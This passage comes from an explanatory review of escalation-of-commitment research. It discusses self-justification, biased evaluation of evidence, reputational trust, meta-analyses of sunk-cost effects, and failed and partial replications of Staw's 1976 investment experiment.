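When players were responsible, they reached the second bet only if they had just decided to place the first, so these rounds contained hands they liked at that moment. A yes-or-no answer from earlier in the session captures only part of that preference, and the rest would look like an effect of responsibility. The effect in this experiment also did not depend measurably on how bad the hand was, whereas self-justification should operate mainly after failure, as Staw argued in 1976. In the first poker experiment, responsibility did matter more for bad hands, but nearly everyone bets on good hands, which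 leaves little room for responsibility to increase betting on them.

The experiment with 257 undergraduates in *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* has the same ambiguity. Responsibility contributed to the bias but was not necessary for it, since people showed it even when someone had overruled their choice and the option adopted instead had done well. The bias was strongest when events contradicted their expectations. The researchers read this as self-justification, and people may well want to defend a judgment that nobody acted on. But a person whose choice was overruled usually still prefers it, so the result also fits Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' account.

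### Seeing the evidence differently

Prospect theory and self-justification both assume that people know how badly things are going. Schultze and colleagues tested whether people who made the first decision read the evidence more favorably. In three experiments, these people judged the reports they had more favorably, but the researchers found no sign that they looked for good news, as Staw had suggested in 1981 they might.

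In a fourth experiment, participants read expert reports for and against further investment, then divided €20 million between two divisions. Those who had made the first decision rated the favorable reports as relatively better than the other participants did. They also put more into the failing division, an average of €10.05 million compared with €7.74 million. The difference in ratings statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in investment. The analysis can't rule out that people first decided to invest and then judged the reports to match.

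Biased reading of the reports would make escalation look more like an honest mistake, because investing more is reasonable if the reports seem to support it. But self-justification might be what makes the unfavorable reports look weak. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that a simple preference for one's own choice could do the same. On current evidence, self-justification probably contributes to escalation, but the responsibility effect cannot establish this, because preference and biased reading can also produce that effect.

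### Saving face

Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, tested whether escalation also earns people the trust of others. They preregistered three experiments, publishing their plans in advance, and analyzed the 2,620 of 3,888 participants who passed comprehension checks.

In the first study, people read about a chief executive who had finished 90 percent of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive who finished the product higher on integrity than the one who stopped (4.10 against 3.77) and higher on benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in perceived ability was smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the higher ratings may have reflected general liking, since people also rated the persistent executive as funnier.

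The second experiment tested these opinions with money. Participants received a small sum and could send any part of it to a partner who had supposedly made the executive's decision. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return a share. Participants sent 60 percent of their money to partners who had escalated and 47 percent to those who had not, which Dorison and colleagues report as a relative difference of 29 percent. The trust was partly deserved. In the third experiment, people who chose to escalate returned 35 percent of the tripled money, compared with 31 percent for those who chose to stop.

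If the hope of being trusted drives escalation, people should escalate more when others can see their decision. In the third experiment, some participants knew that their partner would see their decision and might send more or less money in response, while others knew that it would stay private. The two groups escalated about equally often. The odds of escalating were 1.05 times as high in public as in private (95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32), so a large effect is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

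Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so fully that they follow them even in private. That could be true, but it explains away the one result that counted against the social explanation. Perhaps people instead don't know that persistence earns trust, or a stranger with a few cents to send matters too little to influence them. The insecure administrators in Fox and Staw's simulation had more to fear if others saw them fail.

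The loss of trust gives leaders a real reason not to stop, whatever part it plays in causing escalation. Dorison told the Georgetown McDonough School of Business that his 2024 study with Ariella Kristal found leaders can avoid this loss by publicly pledging, before the results are in, to change course if a specific condition occurs. If it does and they stop, they are keeping a promise. Brockner, Shaw and Rubin's participants were in much the same position in 1979, when they announced, before the counter started, how much they were willing to lose.

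## Does the evidence hold up when it is pooled and repeated?

Most of the early escalation experiments had a few dozen people in each group, and results from groups that small can easily arise by chance or overstate the effect. Researchers can check these findings by pooling many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives larger studies more weight, or by repeating a study with more people.

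### The meta-analyses

By 2012, researchers had studied escalation for more than 35 years and proposed many causes. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues sorted these causes into Staw and Ross's four classes and pooled the evidence on them.

An average is most useful when the studies behind it measured the same thing, which can be hard to achieve with anticipated regret. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, read the 2012 meta-analysis as treating regret as a deterrent to escalation. But a manager can expect to regret either continuing a bad project or dropping a good one. In an experiment with 280 people that Nickel and colleagues cite, expecting to regret continuing reduced escalation and expecting to regret withdrawing increased it, so a single average for "regret" would combine two opposite effects.

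Separate meta-analyses have examined the sunk cost effect. Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 estimates and also found a clear effect. Its size differed between decisions to use something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, and decisions to spend more on something unfinished, and only the second kind resembles escalation.

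A large sunk-cost effect may be partly sensible. Experimenters who tell people that a company has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget usually also tell them that the project is 90 percent finished, so it needs only another $1 million. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately in 1993 and found that closeness to completion mattered, while the amount spent did not. A sunk-cost effect does not imply a responsibility effect either, since people also respond to costs that somebody else incurred. Christopher Olivola (2018) found that people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when another person had gone to trouble and expense over it.

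Publication bias can also distort any meta-analysis. Journals prefer positive results, and if studies with null results go unpublished, the average published effect is too high. Statistical tests for this bias are based on whether small studies have unusually large effects, but they are unreliable when the studies differ as much in method as escalation experiments do. Repeating a published study with more people is a more direct check.

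In a 2007 study by Kin Fai Ellick Wong and Jessica Kwong, people imagined waiting for a bus and betting on whether it would arrive in time. Responsibility for the bet accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in willingness to continue it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, by Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, repeated the scenario with 568 Americans and found that responsibility accounted for 0.1 percent. The replication merged two of the original experiments and changed some wording, but neither change seems big enough to explain the drop. Selective publication doesn't fully explain the published record, since some failures to find the effect were published, as the next few studies show. Still, a pooled estimate of the responsibility effect from 2012 is more likely to be too high than too low.

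### Repeating Staw's experiment

Ming Singer and Alan Singer reported the earliest failure to replicate Staw's result in 1985 and 1986. They ran only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, where people make the first choice themselves and then see it fail. Their 96 participants put 46 percent of the new money into the failing division, compared with 64.8 percent in Staw's experiment.

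Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven comparisons between bad and good results, with 365 business students who had all made the first choice. They used Staw's figures but relabeled the spending. In some runs they also changed the years to quarters, in case students thought an investment had time to pay off in five years but not in five quarters.

| Spending and students | Period between decisions | People | Reinvested after bad results | Reinvested after good results |
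|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, MBA students | 5 years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | 5 years | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | 5 quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | 5 years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | 5 quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | 5 years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
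| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | 5 quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Only two of the seven comparisons differed in the same direction as Staw's result, and neither difference was statistically significant. On average, students reinvested 54.1 percent after bad results and 55.2 percent after good ones. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that escalation bias does not carry over well to marketing decisions.

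Like Staw's own gap between bad and good results, though, this comparison mixes a lean toward one's own choice with a lean toward the weaker division. Taking an even split as the starting point, one can write:

- Share after bad results = 50% + lean toward own choice + lean toward weaker division
- Share after good results = 50% + lean toward own choice − lean toward weaker division

For Staw's students, who reinvested 64.8 and 46.0 percent, this gives a lean of 5.4 points toward their own choice and 9.4 points toward the weaker division. For Armstrong and colleagues' students, it gives a lean of 4.7 points toward their own choice and 0.6 points away from the weaker division. The latter group was almost as attached to its own choice as Staw's students had been, but was not inclined to prop up the weaker division.

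Armstrong and colleagues had no participants who inherited the first decision, so they could not test whether responsibility caused that attachment.

Białek and colleagues included them. They translated the case into Polish, recruited 425 people through social media, word of mouth and a paid online panel, and dropped those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly, which left 365. Responsibility had no measurable effect on the allocations (p = 0.83), nor did it interact with the division's results (p = 0.70). People put more money into the division that was doing well, the reverse of what Staw had found.

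Białek and colleagues also tested whether people who are good with numbers, or who tend to question their first intuitions, escalate less. Neither trait predicted the allocations. But the sample showed no escalation, so there was little for either trait to predict, as the researchers partly concede.

Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, turned the problem into an economics experiment. They separated bad news about an investment from an actual financial loss, which Staw's case combines. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. Responsibility therefore seems to matter in combination with a loss, which fits Staw's theory better than a general attachment to one's own choices would.

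### The 2025 replication

Dhanda and colleagues stayed closest to Staw's materials. They preregistered the study and ran it online in November 2018 with 400 American adults, whose average age was 39. Participants who had made the first choice gave the original division more money than those who had inherited that choice. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual answers), compared with 0.49 in Staw's study. The other two effects did not replicate. Participants gave more after good results than after bad ones, the reverse of Staw's finding, and there was no significant interaction between results and responsibility for the first choice.

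| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | $8.41 million | $11.49 million |
| Predecessor | $6.99 million | $9.02 million |

Participants who had chosen a division gave it 42 percent of the money after bad results and 57 percent after good ones, so by the same arithmetic as before, they showed almost no lean toward their own choice. Participants who had inherited the choice leaned away from their predecessor's division by 10 points, or $2 million. Oddly, then, the responsibility effect appeared even though the choosers didn't favor their own division.

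People may distrust a predecessor's judgment. Or everyone may want to even things up by funding the division that missed out last time, but the choosers' attachment to their own pick cancels this out. The data fit both explanations. Either way, the choosers gave a failing division less than half the money, so they hardly escalated their commitment to it.

Dhanda and colleagues are too generous in counting the responsibility effect as support for self-justification. Someone whose choice has succeeded has nothing to justify, yet responsibility raised investment by $2.47 million after good results and by only $1.42 million after bad ones. The increase after bad results, which matters most for the theory, is about 0.3 standard deviations. It is statistically significant when tested alone but not after the usual correction for comparing all four groups.

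### Pooling the replications

Staw based his case for self-justification on the interaction between responsibility and results. Three experiments tested this interaction, and they can be pooled by averaging the effect of responsibility on investment after bad results minus its effect after good results. Calculated from the published statistics, this difference was 0.61 standard deviations in Staw's data and −0.22 in Dhanda and colleagues'. In Białek and colleagues' data, its size was about 0.08, but its sign cannot be determined from the test statistic.

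Weighted by sample size, the average is between 0.03 and 0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Bad luck doesn't convincingly explain the replications' results either, because each had a better than 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction as large as Staw's.

The small original sample probably explains much of this. With about 60 students per group, Staw's estimate of the interaction had a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.1, so the true effect could have been far smaller than he reported.

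The evidence for the main effect of responsibility is stronger. The effect averages about 0.28 standard deviations across the three experiments, but the two replications differ by more than chance would easily produce. Something about the people or the procedure must have affected the results.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) ran the same task 2,000 times on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. After bad results, the models gave the failing division less money when they had made the first choice themselves than when someone else had made it. This is weak evidence about people, partly because the models may have learned from texts that warn against sunk costs.

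### Why the results differ

Researchers need to explain why people stopped favoring the weaker division after 1976, and why responsibility affected Dhanda and colleagues' participants but not Białek and colleagues'.

The most likely explanation for the shift away from the weaker division is that the case has no right answer, and students in the 1970s may have had different ideas from adults in 2018 about whether to rescue a weak division or back a strong one. Changed materials can't explain the shift, because Dhanda and colleagues used Staw's case and found a strong preference for the division that was recovering. Culture can't explain it either, because their participants were American, like Staw's. Dhanda and colleagues doubt explanations based on the passage of time, because other experiments of similar age have replicated well. But a preference between two defensible investments is more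 likely to change over time than, say, a basic error in judging probabilities.

The disagreement over responsibility has other possible explanations. One is that Białek and colleagues did not ask participants to explain their first choice in writing, and writing down reasons might well commit people to them. But Dhanda and colleagues describe asking for an explanation after the second allocation, when it could no longer affect how participants divided the money. If that was the only explanation they asked for, the responsibility effect does not depend on written reasons. Białek and colleagues also had no attention checks, and inattentive participants would hardly notice who had made the first decision. Only 11 percent split the money equally, which Białek and colleagues take as a sign that people were trying, but careless participants could also have split it unequally.

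Culture may play a part. Białek and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Pedell, Rötzel and Seethamraju in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. Comparing one Polish sample with one American sample can't show whether it does, because the two studies also differed in language, recruitment and procedure.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that almost no experiments on responsibility have had real consequences. It found the responsibility effect in poker games that had them, so the effect isn't just a product of careless answers to a hypothetical case. The evidence on sunk costs is less clear. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found the usual effect when people answered hypothetical scenarios and the reverse when the same people made decisions in a behavioral task.

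"Responsibility" may also be too crude a label for what these experiments vary. Nickel and colleagues summarize two experiments with 208 people by Lee and colleagues (2024). People escalated most when they had set a goal themselves, less when someone had assigned it to them, and least when they had inherited it. Responsibility did not explain the pattern. A replication could copy Staw's instructions exactly and still fail if its participants didn't see the first choice as their own goal.

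People's past decisions can also affect whether they escalate. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers, comparing those who had earlier persisted with a failure and those who had earlier dropped a promising project. Having persisted too long reduced later escalation through anticipated regret, but only among managers who worried relatively little about avoiding losses. Having quit too early increased escalation among managers strongly focused on gains. Working adults have had more chances than students to make either mistake, so studies of the two groups could produce different results. However, Armstrong and colleagues found no significant difference between students with and without business experience, and conditional results like Nickel's need to be replicated before they can explain much.

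The wording of the choice also affects escalation. Gilad Feldman and Wong (2018) argued that bad news makes people want to act, whatever the action is. Across four experiments, people escalated an average of 0.37 standard deviations more when continuing was described as action and stopping as inaction than when the descriptions were reversed. This is hard to reconcile with Rubin and Brockner's counter experiments, in one of which people persisted longer when they could continue by doing nothing. The results may differ because the counter brought a steadily rising cost rather than sudden bad news, so nothing prompted people to act.

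Action framing is a poor explanation for the failures to repeat Staw's result, because his task had no "do nothing" option. It is more relevant to experiments where people simply choose between continuing and stopping. In those, describing continuation as "invest the remaining funds" instead of "let the project run" may unintentionally change how much people escalate.
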